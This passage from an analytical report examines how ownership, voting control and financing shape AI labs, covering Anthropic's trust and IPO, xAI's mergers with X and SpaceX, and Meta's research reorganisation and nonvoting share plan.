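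This fourth director matters because the founders elect the board's other three members. If the trustees thought Dario Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, they could not dismiss him or stop the release themselves, because they have no authority over management or strategy. They would have to work through the board. If three of the trust's directors wanted to replace him and the founders' three did not, the trust's fourth director would decide. If that director sided with Amodei, the trustees would need either the committee's approval or the employees' support to replace the director.

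Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, unlike the OpenAI employees who helped bring Altman back in 2023, and they might well use it to support founders they have worked with for years. But the commentator Zvi, who read the prospectus closely, explains that employees get special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes would therefore have given up the most personal profit, and they might be more willing than OpenAI's staff were to back a costly delay.

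The trust can be sure of three board seats, the same number as the founders, and it shares control of the seventh, so it is misleading to say that the trust controls the board.

### Money and computing from shareholders without votes

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion. It still had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, because sales had paid for most of its spending. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the net loss was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.

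Anthropic sold shares in its IPO on 18 November at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO in history, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and ended the second day at $88.91. Each founder sold about $280 million worth. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs from the IPO and a private sale to several suppliers. Added to the cash it held in June, that comes to almost $250 billion.

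Many of Anthropic's large shareholders also sell it computing. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, by the investor site Augment. Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the IPO, which halved the $20 billion of further financing it had offered. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of shares. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers Anthropic loans to pay for some of it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

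Anthropic sends much more money back to its investors. When Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing on Azure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). By the time of the prospectus, it owed Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion for cloud computing. It had also agreed to pay up to $86 billion to two smaller cloud companies for Nvidia chips, and $120.5 billion to lease SpaceX's computers, a lease either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

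Anthropic has agreed to pay a total of more than $475 billion for computing capacity over seven to ten years, and it must pay most of that even if it doesn't use the capacity. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts the total at over $750 billion including chip leases, and Zvi puts it at roughly $800 billion.

These fixed payments are probably the suppliers' greatest influence on the lab. Spread evenly, $475 billion comes to between $48 billion and $68 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate, so the payments could equal most of its current revenue. To meet them and pay its staff of about 5,300, Anthropic has to keep growing, which it can do only by selling better models.

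Anthropic can still afford to delay a model despite these payments. Six months of payments would total between $24 billion and $34 billion, which Anthropic could cover from its reserves even if it sold nothing. In practice, it would keep selling its existing models. A pause of several years would be much harder, especially if customers moved to rivals.

A lab's choice of chips can also give suppliers influence over it. Engineers must adapt their software to each type of chip, so a lab that relies on Google's chips cannot quickly move a large training run to Nvidia's. Anthropic has reduced this risk by using several suppliers, none of which accounts for much more than a quarter of the $475 billion.

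Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all have AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Any of them might want to keep scarce chips for its own lab, but it would lose a very large customer, and Google and Microsoft would also damage their own investments. Google has so far put paying customers ahead of many of its own researchers. No published evidence shows a supplier telling Anthropic what to study. The suppliers seem to influence how much Anthropic must earn and how quickly it can grow, which affects its research less directly.

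### Research, safety promises and rivals

Anthropic told investors it had chosen not to build image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at cybersecurity work. Both decisions cost it potential sales. The first may also have been good business, since companies pay well for coding tools and Anthropic was short of chips. Olah's vote in Founder LLC gives interpretability research a defender among the owners, which few research teams at other labs have.

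Anthropic has not kept all its safety promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it should have in place as its models become more capable. The policy once committed the company to stop development if its models became too capable for it to control. In early 2026, a third version replaced that binding commitment with plans that Anthropic is free to change. SaferAI, an organisation that rates labs' safety policies, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, which put it in the same "weak" category as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

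The trustees did not publicly object. Their appointees were not yet a majority of the board, so the episode is weak evidence of how a trust with its full powers would behave. Anthropic was a PBC with safety-minded founders, but that was not enough to preserve the commitment. Shareholder votes probably did not cause the change, because Amazon and Google had no votes and the company was still private.

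At about the same time, Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use even though the Pentagon penalised it heavily. The same owners and managers gave up a different safety commitment. One possible reason for the difference is that halting development would have let rivals get ahead in every market, whereas refusing the Pentagon put only part of the business at risk.

Competition is also prominent in the prospectus. According to Zvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having its AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but made its other commitments on slowing down conditional on other labs doing the same.

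Dario Amodei had argued in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that even an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On the day of the listing he went further than the prospectus, promising that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

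These statements are compatible if Anthropic would hold back a particular model that failed its tests but would not slow its research as a whole unless others did. The difficult case would be a model Anthropic was unsure about when a rival was about to release a better one. Amodei's promise would require Anthropic to wait, but the reasoning in the prospectus would give it a strong motive to resolve its doubts in favor of release.

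The founders' votes do not help with that problem. They prevent shareholders from forcing Anthropic to release a model, but they don't stop customers from switching to OpenAI or researchers from leaving. If rivals put more pressure on Anthropic than shareholders do, the votes protect it from the weaker source.

### Is it better to trust the founders than the shareholders?

Anthropic defends the structure by arguing that shareholders might press for quick profits when the public needs caution. Without the Class F share, an investor who disliked a long delay could campaign to replace the three directors elected in the general vote. The structure also makes a hostile takeover very difficult, which matters if the buyer might misuse the technology. Altman cited the same concern about investor pressure as a reason to keep OpenAI private. Anthropic's founders evidently think they can list the company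 and keep investors' money without giving investors control.

Investors did not seem to mind. They ordered nearly seven times the number of shares available, even though Anthropic had warned that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several share classes have done better after listing than those with a single class. But successful founders can most easily insist on extra votes, so the figures do not show that founder control makes companies perform better, let alone behave more safely.

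The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue by lowering the holding required to $2 million of shares. Before the IPO, they would have needed over $19 billion of shares at the $965 billion valuation given in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Investors could sue because Anthropic was too cautious or too reckless, but the lenient legal test for PBC directors makes either case hard to win.

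Shareholders sometimes ask for more caution. The Straits Times reports that activist investors raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. An investor with a similar complaint about Anthropic could win a vote only if the founders supported the investor or were deadlocked.

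Anthropic, unlike Meta, has a trust. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was one of the most interesting experiments he had seen in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in selecting the first trustees might preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trust's independence. The trustees choose their own successors, so the founders' early influence could last a long time.

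Zvi thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its supporters can answer that trustees don't have to judge a model themselves if they appoint directors who can. Narasimhan has relevant experience, since he runs a company that has to prove its drugs are safe before selling them. But he and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and neither is an AI researcher. They depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them what the models can do, much as OpenAI's safety committee depends on OpenAI's staff.

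Seven founders can also check one another, unlike a single controlling owner. They have stayed together for more than five years, which makes management stable but may also mean they share blind spots. Most of their wealth is in Anthropic stock. Their pledge to give away 80% of it reduces what they can spend on themselves, but a higher share price would still mean more money for the causes they care about.

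Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or opposed a release. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that clearly settles who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

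## xAI's mergers with X and SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok AI models, in 2023. He merged it with his social network X (formerly Twitter) in 2025 and with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX went public that June. Musk held a majority of the votes in all three companies before they merged, according to SpaceX's IPO prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The mergers therefore gave xAI a much richer parent while leaving Musk in control, which makes it easier to distinguish the effects of money from the effects of control.

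### A benefit corporation for about a year

xAI began operations in March 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a form similar to a Delaware PBC. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report, which is stricter than Delaware's rule for PBCs.

xAI gave up this status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A summary of CNBC's reporting on Dailymotion adds that xAI never published an impact report, and that Musk's lawyer was still calling it a PBC in May 2025, in court filings against OpenAI. xAI was not a charity, so it could make the change without the kind of review that two attorneys general gave OpenAI.

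Losing its benefit corporation status probably had little effect on xAI's decisions, since directors of benefit corporations have a lot of discretion and Musk had the votes to choose xAI's directors. But the loss ended xAI's duty to publish outside assessments, which would have helped people judge how the mergers affected its safety work.

### How the mergers worked

On 28 March 2025 a new holding company acquired both xAI and X in an all-share merger, paying the owners of each with its own shares instead of cash. Musk announced that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting X's debts.

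SpaceX acquired the holding company on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to ICT Business' *Musk Consolidates Assets; SpaceX Acquires xAI*. Each xAI share, priced at $75.46, became 0.1433 SpaceX shares, according to SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI*. xAI's owners therefore received about a fifth of the combined company.

When unrelated companies merge, each bargains for a better exchange ratio. A person who controls both may gain from a ratio that hurts the other shareholders. Suppose Musk had owned 40% of SpaceX and 50% of xAI (invented figures), and xAI had really been worth only $150 billion. The combined company would be worth $1.15 trillion, and xAI's owners would receive a fifth of that, or $230 billion. They would gain $80 billion at the expense of SpaceX's owners. Musk would lose $32 billion on his SpaceX shares but gain $40 billion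 on his xAI shares, leaving him $8 billion better off. SpaceX's other shareholders would lose $48 billion.

### The case for calling it a bailout

The AI business, including X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* calculates that SpaceX paid about 66 times the combined revenue of xAI and X, whereas investors had valued OpenAI at 25 times its revenue and Anthropic at 19 times. The Anthropic valuation was several months old, so the real gap was smaller, but both rivals were growing very quickly. Sacra also notes that SpaceX's planned IPO gave xAI's investors a way to sell their shares. Some of them had helped Musk buy Twitter for $44 billion in 2022.

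Musk had faced a similar complaint over Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a struggling solar company that he chaired. Tesla shareholders sued him, calling the deal a bailout, but a Delaware court ruled in 2022 that Tesla had paid a fair price.

The companies' last valuations before the merger suggest that SpaceX's shareholders did not get a bad deal. GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal* reports that investors had valued SpaceX at $800 billion and xAI at $230 billion. At those prices, xAI's owners would have been entitled to about 22% of the combined company, slightly more than they got. Both figures came from private deals, though, because neither company was publicly traded then.

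Musk justified merging xAI with SpaceX by arguing that "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale". SpaceX plans to launch solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips, starting as early as 2028, but warns in its prospectus that they may never be commercially viable. Even if they are, xAI could have bought launches from SpaceX, so the plan doesn't explain why the companies had to merge in early 2026.

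SpaceX's shares have risen since the merger, though nobody can know what they would have been worth without xAI. The merger priced SpaceX at about $105 a share, adjusted for a later share split. SpaceX sold shares in its IPO at $135, and they were trading at about $150 in October, according to onvista's *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn aus* (2026).

### What the law asks of a conflicted owner

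SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas law allows a deal in which a director has a conflict of interest if informed, disinterested directors or shareholders approve it, or if it is fair to the company. *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026) reports that SpaceX and xAI hired separate law firms for the merger. Using separate firms is a fairly weak safeguard, because lawyers advise on a deal but do not decide whether to accept it.

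SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy for its audit committee to review such deals only when it went public, four months after the merger. In October 2026 Musk confirmed that SpaceX and Tesla had formed special committees to consider merging. He said he could not join their discussions because he was "a conflicted party", according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off*.

A shareholder who thinks SpaceX overpaid for xAI would now find it very hard to sue. Under the bylaws that took effect with the IPO, shareholders must own 3% of the company, about $53 billion of shares at the IPO price, to sue on its behalf. They would also have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct or something similarly serious. The much lower ownership threshold for suing on Anthropic's behalf does not apply to SpaceX, because SpaceX is not a public benefit corporation.

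Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, is one of the few people who could meet the threshold alone, since he and his investment firm, Valor, hold nearly 4% of the shares. But he too has a conflict of interest, because Valor leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts that require about $20 billion in payments. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees those payments.

Other shareholders cannot outvote Musk either. After the IPO, he held about 46% of the shares and 82% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Only holders of these ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he owns about 92% of them. SpaceX also has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, and no group of co-founders with votes, to check him.

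### Data from X and money from the stock market

X gave xAI an audience for Grok and access to people's posts, which xAI uses to train Grok and keep its answers up to date. In March 2026, Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users, 117 million of whom used Grok's AI features. But xAI had begun offering Grok to X's users in November 2023, more than a year before the companies merged. Musk controlled both companies and could arrange this without a merger, so the merger probably added little. The merger also tied the lab more closely to a struggling business. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) points out that X and xAI together earned about a third less in the first quarter of 2026 than Twitter alone had before Musk bought it.

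SpaceX mainly contributed money. The table combines figures from the prospectus with quarterly results from onvista, S&P Global (2026), SiliconANGLE (2026) and Sriram's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). All amounts are in billions of dollars and include X.

| Period | AI revenue | AI operating profit or loss | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |
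| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8 | −2.5 | 7.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.6 | −1.3 | 15.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 7.6 | +0.4 | 16.4 |

SpaceX could not have paid for its AI spending out of existing profits. Its main source of profit was Starlink, its satellite internet service, whose 2025 operating profit of $4.4 billion would have covered about 25 days of AI spending at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX instead relied on lenders and new shareholders. It had a $20 billion short-term loan outstanding in April, raised about $86 billion in the IPO, and then sold $25 billion of bonds (SpaceX, 2026).

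AI capital spending was already rising before the merger, from $0.5 billion in 2023 to $12.7 billion in 2025, while xAI was raising its own money. It doubled again in the second quarter of 2026, and most of that quarter had passed before the IPO money arrived. An independent xAI might have continued to find private investors, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI had far more revenue, and xAI probably could not have borrowed and raised as much on its own as SpaceX did.

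Listed shares also let SpaceX buy other companies without using cash. In the second quarter it agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. Cursor records what programmers ask for and how they correct the results, and SpaceX expected this data to improve Grok's training. The lab needed it because rivals had strong coding products of their own.

### Renting Colossus to a competitor

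xAI built its Colossus data centres to train and run Grok. It got the first 100,000 chips running in 122 days, whereas a new data centre of similar size typically takes about two years. By March 2026 Colossus and its successor, Colossus II, had about one gigawatt of computing capacity.

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 of Colossus's Nvidia chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Grok. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, or about $3,850 per chip, until May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months. The full monthly rent was about 1.5 times what the AI business, including X, had earned in the entire first quarter. Anthropic would keep the rights to its models and data, and after three months either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

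The May terms add up to roughly $45 billion over three years, but Anthropic and SpaceX later expanded the arrangement. By the time of its prospectus, Anthropic put the cost of its SpaceX lease at $120.5 billion. Google, which also owns SpaceX shares, has a computing agreement with SpaceX reported to be worth $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). Reflection AI, another AI developer, also rents chips from SpaceX.

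Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes SpaceX as making money from idle computers rather than sacrificing its own lab for rent. If Grok's researchers and users did not need the chips, renting them out did not hold the lab back and helped to pay for more. SpaceX similarly told investors that it had enough capacity for both Anthropic and its own models, and it was training Grok 5 on Colossus II at the time.

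The idle chips suggest that Grok was not attracting enough customers to fill the data centres. Morningstar argues that if Grok were SpaceX's main competitive advantage, Anthropic would be the last company SpaceX would rent Grok's training computers to. An independent xAI might well have rented them to Anthropic too, though, since it was losing billions of dollars and would have needed the money even more.

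The contracts may matter more once the lab needs the chips. SpaceX can take them back on 90 days' notice, much sooner than Google can recover capacity from customers with long contracts. But using all 325,000 chips for a six-month Grok training run would cost SpaceX $7.5 billion in rent, more than twice what the AI business earned in 2025. It would also show SpaceX's other customers that they could lose their capacity too.

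SpaceX increasingly depends on this income. Most of its $7.6 billion of AI revenue in the third quarter came from renting out computing, and Sriram describes the business as closer to a cloud provider than an AI lab. One customer, apparently Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* reports that the company expects to have about three gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026 and to add another ten in 2027. If SpaceX builds on that scale for customers, it will no longer be renting out only the capacity Grok doesn't need.

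Musk also has a personal incentive to favour computing in space. In March 2026 SpaceX replaced a share award he had received from xAI with 302 million restricted shares. He can already vote these shares. To own them outright, he must raise SpaceX's market value and complete data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year, and none of the conditions concerns Grok's quality or safety.

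### Departures and safety

xAI had twelve founders, including Musk, and half of them had left by mid-February 2026. Kyle Kosic and Christian Szegedy went before the merger with X. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, and Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of illness. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures about a week after the SpaceX merger.

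The SpaceX merger cannot have caused the first four departures, unless perhaps some of the four expected it, and Yang had a medical reason for leaving. The merger may have affected the timing of the last two. GDN Online reports that some xAI executives could take cash for their shares instead of SpaceX stock, and a researcher who can cash out has less reason to stay. But rival labs were also recruiting aggressively, and Google DeepMind lost senior researchers the same year without changing owners.

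There is less evidence on safety. In January 2026, before SpaceX bought the lab, regulators in several countries began investigating Grok because X users had used it to make sexualised images of real people. X made the problem worse by letting people create and publish such images in the same place. Sacra notes that companies using Grok to generate content for their customers typically have to add their own safeguards.

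Neither merger convincingly explains these weaknesses. Grok was already part of X before the first merger, and the image scandal came before the second. Musk could have ordered stricter safeguards at any point, whichever company owned the lab.

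## Meta's reorganisation of its research labs

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta much as Musk controls SpaceX, but Meta's AI labs, unlike xAI, have not changed owners. Since 2025, Meta has put its academic research lab under new management, kept the weights of a leading model private and then released a downloadable version. Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes throughout, so a change of ownership cannot explain these decisions.

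### Why outside shareholders cannot stop him

In April 2026 Zuckerberg had 60.8% of Meta's votes, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He owned about 342 million of the company's 2.54 billion shares, or 13.5%. Almost all of his shares are Class B, which carry ten votes each, whereas the publicly traded Class A shares carry one. CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* gives slightly lower figures for October: 60.6% of the votes and 13.4% of the shares.

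Zuckerberg can elect every director by himself, as Gerut (2026) explains in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. He has about 61% of the votes, while BlackRock, the largest outside shareholder in the proxy statement, has 2.8%. The other shareholders would bear more than 86% of any loss on AI, but they could not outvote him even if they all opposed him.

The results of Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 give some idea of what shareholders other than Zuckerberg want. Meta does not publish results by share class, though ICCR (2026) backed a proposal asking it to. *Meta AGM Results*, from the governance newsletter corpgov, estimated them by assuming that Zuckerberg had followed the board's recommendations and subtracting his votes.

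| Vote in May 2026 | All votes in favour | Estimate without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| End the two-class share structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Report on the use of data for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Re-elect Zuckerberg as a director | 93.6% | 79.4% |
| Re-elect John Elkann as a director | 82.7% | 44.6% |

Outside shareholders overwhelmingly wanted equal voting rights, and would have voted Elkann off the board. But most also wanted to keep Zuckerberg, and the AI proposal would have failed even without his votes. Shareholders did not vote on whether Meta should spend less on AI, so the meeting did not directly test support for his plans. The board argues that having two classes of shares lets it and the managers focus on the long term.

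### A university-style lab inside Facebook

Facebook, as Meta was then called, started Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in late 2013 with Yann LeCun as its founding director. LeCun later won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Ten years after FAIR began, Meta said that competition for researchers had already been fierce at the time and that Zuckerberg had travelled to recruit them himself.

On FAIR's fifth anniversary, Facebook (2018) wrote that the lab's researchers had "the freedom to control their own agenda" and published their work "early and often". Many of them split their time between FAIR and a university. On the lab's tenth anniversary, Meta said in *A Decade of Advancing the State-of-the-Art in AI Through Open Research* (2023) that it was still committed to sharing papers, code and models.

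This freedom was a management policy, so managers could withdraw it. DeepMind's founders could demand conditions when they sold their company, but Facebook built FAIR itself, so there was no sale to bargain over. FAIR was moving closer to the rest of the business well before 2025, and by 2018 it was part of a larger AI organisation that also did applied research and developed technology for products.

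Other teams at Meta built AI products and Llama, a family of language models whose weights the company let outsiders download. According to a National Legal and Policy Center proposal in Meta's 2026 proxy statement, this could make business sense because Meta used its models to earn more from its social networks instead of selling the models. Giving a model away therefore cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend on selling access to theirs.

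### Llama 4 and the new management

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and left Meta further behind its rivals. Its two versions scored 18 and 13 points on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Decoder's *Meta founds Superintelligence Labs with top acquisitions from OpenAI and Google* describes this setback as one apparent reason for Zuckerberg's subsequent reorganisation.

That summer Meta agreed to pay $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, a start-up that labels data for training AI, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. As in a licence-and-hire deal, Meta got the start-up's leader without buying the whole company. Zuckerberg then combined FAIR, the Llama team and the AI product developers into Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang as chief AI officer. Google had merged its two labs two years earlier.

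Meta also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. When that failed, it hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Meta offered some researchers at rival labs hundreds of millions of dollars, and made at least two offers worth $1 billion over several years, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *Meet TBD Lab, Meta’s Superintelligence SWAT Team*. By August it had recruited at least 18 people from OpenAI, which raised pay in response.

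Many of the recruits joined TBD Lab, a new team within Meta Superintelligence Labs that led work on the next Llama model. Nine of Meta's existing infrastructure staff also moved to Meta Superintelligence Labs after some of them received offers from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Meta said it had already planned to move them and adjust their pay.

Zuckerberg named Meta's flexible corporate structure as one of its advantages in building superintelligence, along with its hardware and its huge number of users. His control of the company made the reorganisation less risky for him, because directors who thought he was overpaying could not have dismissed him against his will.

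In November 2025 LeCun told colleagues that he planned to leave Meta and found a start-up, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2025). Fortune described the start-up as a way for him to pursue his own vision of the next generation of AI. A few months earlier, FAIR, which he had founded, had become part of a division under Wang. The timing suggests that FAIR no longer gave him the freedom he wanted, but he may also have left because investors were willing to fund his ideas.

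### From closed weights to a partial reopening

Meta released Muse Spark, the new division's first model, in April 2026 after rebuilding its training methods over nine months. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that the model scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index and ranked among the top five models, but was weaker on long tasks and coding. It was Meta's first AI model without open weights. People could use it through Meta's apps, and a few selected partners could build it into their software.

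Wang said Meta had "plans to open-source future versions". In July Meta introduced models for generating images and video. Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI* treated them as further evidence of a move to closed models. But on 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it called the most powerful open-weight model released by any US company, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*.

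However, Meta had probably not released the weights of its best model. Less than a week later, in Meta's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026), Zuckerberg called a different model, Muse Wonder, "our first frontier model". Meta could hardly have called Muse Spark Open the most powerful American open-weight model if it had already released Muse Wonder's weights.

Releasing weights is also a narrower kind of openness than FAIR's. A programmer can run Muse Spark Open on two powerful desktop computers and adapt it for a particular job. Outside researchers could not learn how Meta trained it without the kind of papers and code FAIR used to publish.

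### How to pay for AI without giving up votes

Meta spent $34.9 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of its revenue, and expected to spend $135–145 billion over the year. Its free cash flow for the quarter was minus $2.1 billion. At that rate, its $82 billion of cash and securities would last almost ten years, but management expected much higher spending. According to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026), management told the board in May that Meta would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as the autumn.

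Zuckerberg's wish to keep control made this money harder to raise. Whenever Meta sells Class A shares or gives them to employees, his voting power falls. For years Meta offset this by buying back shares, which helped raise his voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to about 61%. But it had bought back none for four quarters because it wanted the cash for AI, and in the first nine months of 2026 it paid employees $21 billion in stock.

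Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares before Mark Zuckerberg's share of the vote fell to half. Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion before reaching that point. But Zuckerberg told a committee of three directors that he would not support any significant share sale that reduced his voting power. A founder's control can therefore limit a lab's funding as well as protect it, because the founder can turn down money that the company would otherwise take.

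After eight months and 33 meetings, the committee agreed to create nonvoting Class C shares. Every shareholder would receive one for each existing share, and Meta could sell more to raise money. It could also use them to buy companies and recruit AI researchers, as Hoffman (2026) notes in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*. The committee had asked for Zuckerberg's extra votes to end if he died, left the company or sold much of his stake, but he refused.

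Zuckerberg also wanted the plan so that he could sell shares to fund his philanthropy and pay a wealth tax that Californians were about to vote on. In August he had asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package, according to a lawsuit described in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026). The committee called the request "excessive".

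If he had received 20 shares for each existing one and been free to sell them all, he could have cut his stake from 13.4% to about 0.6% while keeping all his votes. Under the final terms he can freely sell only a fifth of his Class C shares, which would reduce his stake to about 12%. To sell the rest, he must give up or convert an equal number of high-vote shares.

Geo.tv's *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026) notes that Zuckerberg could approve the plan alone, so Class A shareholders had no say. They went to court instead, and Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme* reports ten lawsuits, with the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS among the lead plaintiffs. The complaint Dina describes alleges that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee and breached his duties as controlling shareholder.

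In November Meta agreed not to issue the Class C shares before or during a trial due to start on 19 April 2027. The agreement also delays a planned $60 billion share sale, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. The plaintiffs may still lose or settle. Facebook dropped a similar plan in 2017 after a legal challenge, while Google settled a challenge to its plan and issued non-voting shares in 2014.

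Outside shareholders have had more influence over Meta's funding through the lawsuits than through their votes, but they could not easily use lawsuits to save FAIR or keep Llama open. They can sue over the new shares because Zuckerberg stands to gain personally from them. What a lab should study is an ordinary business decision, so the business judgment rule would almost certainly protect the directors.

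Investors can also sell their shares. Meta's stock fell 3% on 22 October after the company raised the lower end of its spending forecast, Moadel (2026) reports in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*. The lawsuits imply that Zuckerberg's stake is worth about $240 billion, so the fall cost him roughly $7 billion on paper. That gives him a strong reason to care what investors think, even though they cannot remove him. However, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan saw the first signs that the AI investments were paying off, according to the German article *Meta-Aktie tiefer*.

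### What caused the move away from open research?

Zuckerberg already held a majority of Meta's votes when FAIR opened in 2013. Under his control, Meta shared Llama's weights, kept Muse Spark's private, and then opened a version of Muse Spark six months later. His majority meant that nobody could overrule these choices, but it doesn't explain why he made them.

Llama 4's poor reception explains the new management and the hiring spree well, as both followed within months. It explains less well why Meta closed its model weights, because a lab that has fallen behind loses little by sharing its model and may gain users. Meta had more to protect once it had built Muse Spark, which could compete with the best models.

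Competition and cost probably mattered more. The Decoder argues that Meta's enormous spending must eventually pay for itself. That is harder if other companies can offer the same model, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft now do with Muse Spark Open. But competition can also favour openness. According to Mint, Meta released the open version to strengthen its position against Chinese developers, whose models had been gaining ground.

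Safety may have contributed to Meta's decision to keep the first version closed. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because outsiders can modify an open-weight model and run it on their own. It also said the model had passed release criteria based on Meta's safety framework. This work could explain part of the six-month gap between the two versions, but it is only weak evidence that safety motivated the decision.

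A different owner would probably have closed Meta's best models too, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep theirs closed despite their different structures. A chief executive also doesn't need a majority of the votes to redirect research quickly. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, yet it announced its superintelligence team within days of becoming free to pursue AGI.

Zuckerberg's votes would matter more if investors turned against the spending, but so far they have had little reason to. Meta's operating profit fell 37% in the third quarter, but it would have risen about 11% without a $9.9 billion legal charge. If Muse disappointed and profits fell for several years, Meta's shareholders would have to persuade Zuckerberg to cut the AI budget, whereas shareholders of an ordinary company could replace the board.

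## DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the listed Chinese labs

Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek and funded it with profits from a hedge fund, much as Zuckerberg pays for Meta's AI research with profits from advertising. Liang took no money from outside investors until 2026. DeepSeek's main Chinese competitors have different kinds of owners. Qwen is a team inside Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax trade on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Moonshot is a private start-up funded by venture capital. US export controls make it hard for any of these labs to buy the best AI chips, even if their owners have the money.

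### How trading profits paid for DeepSeek

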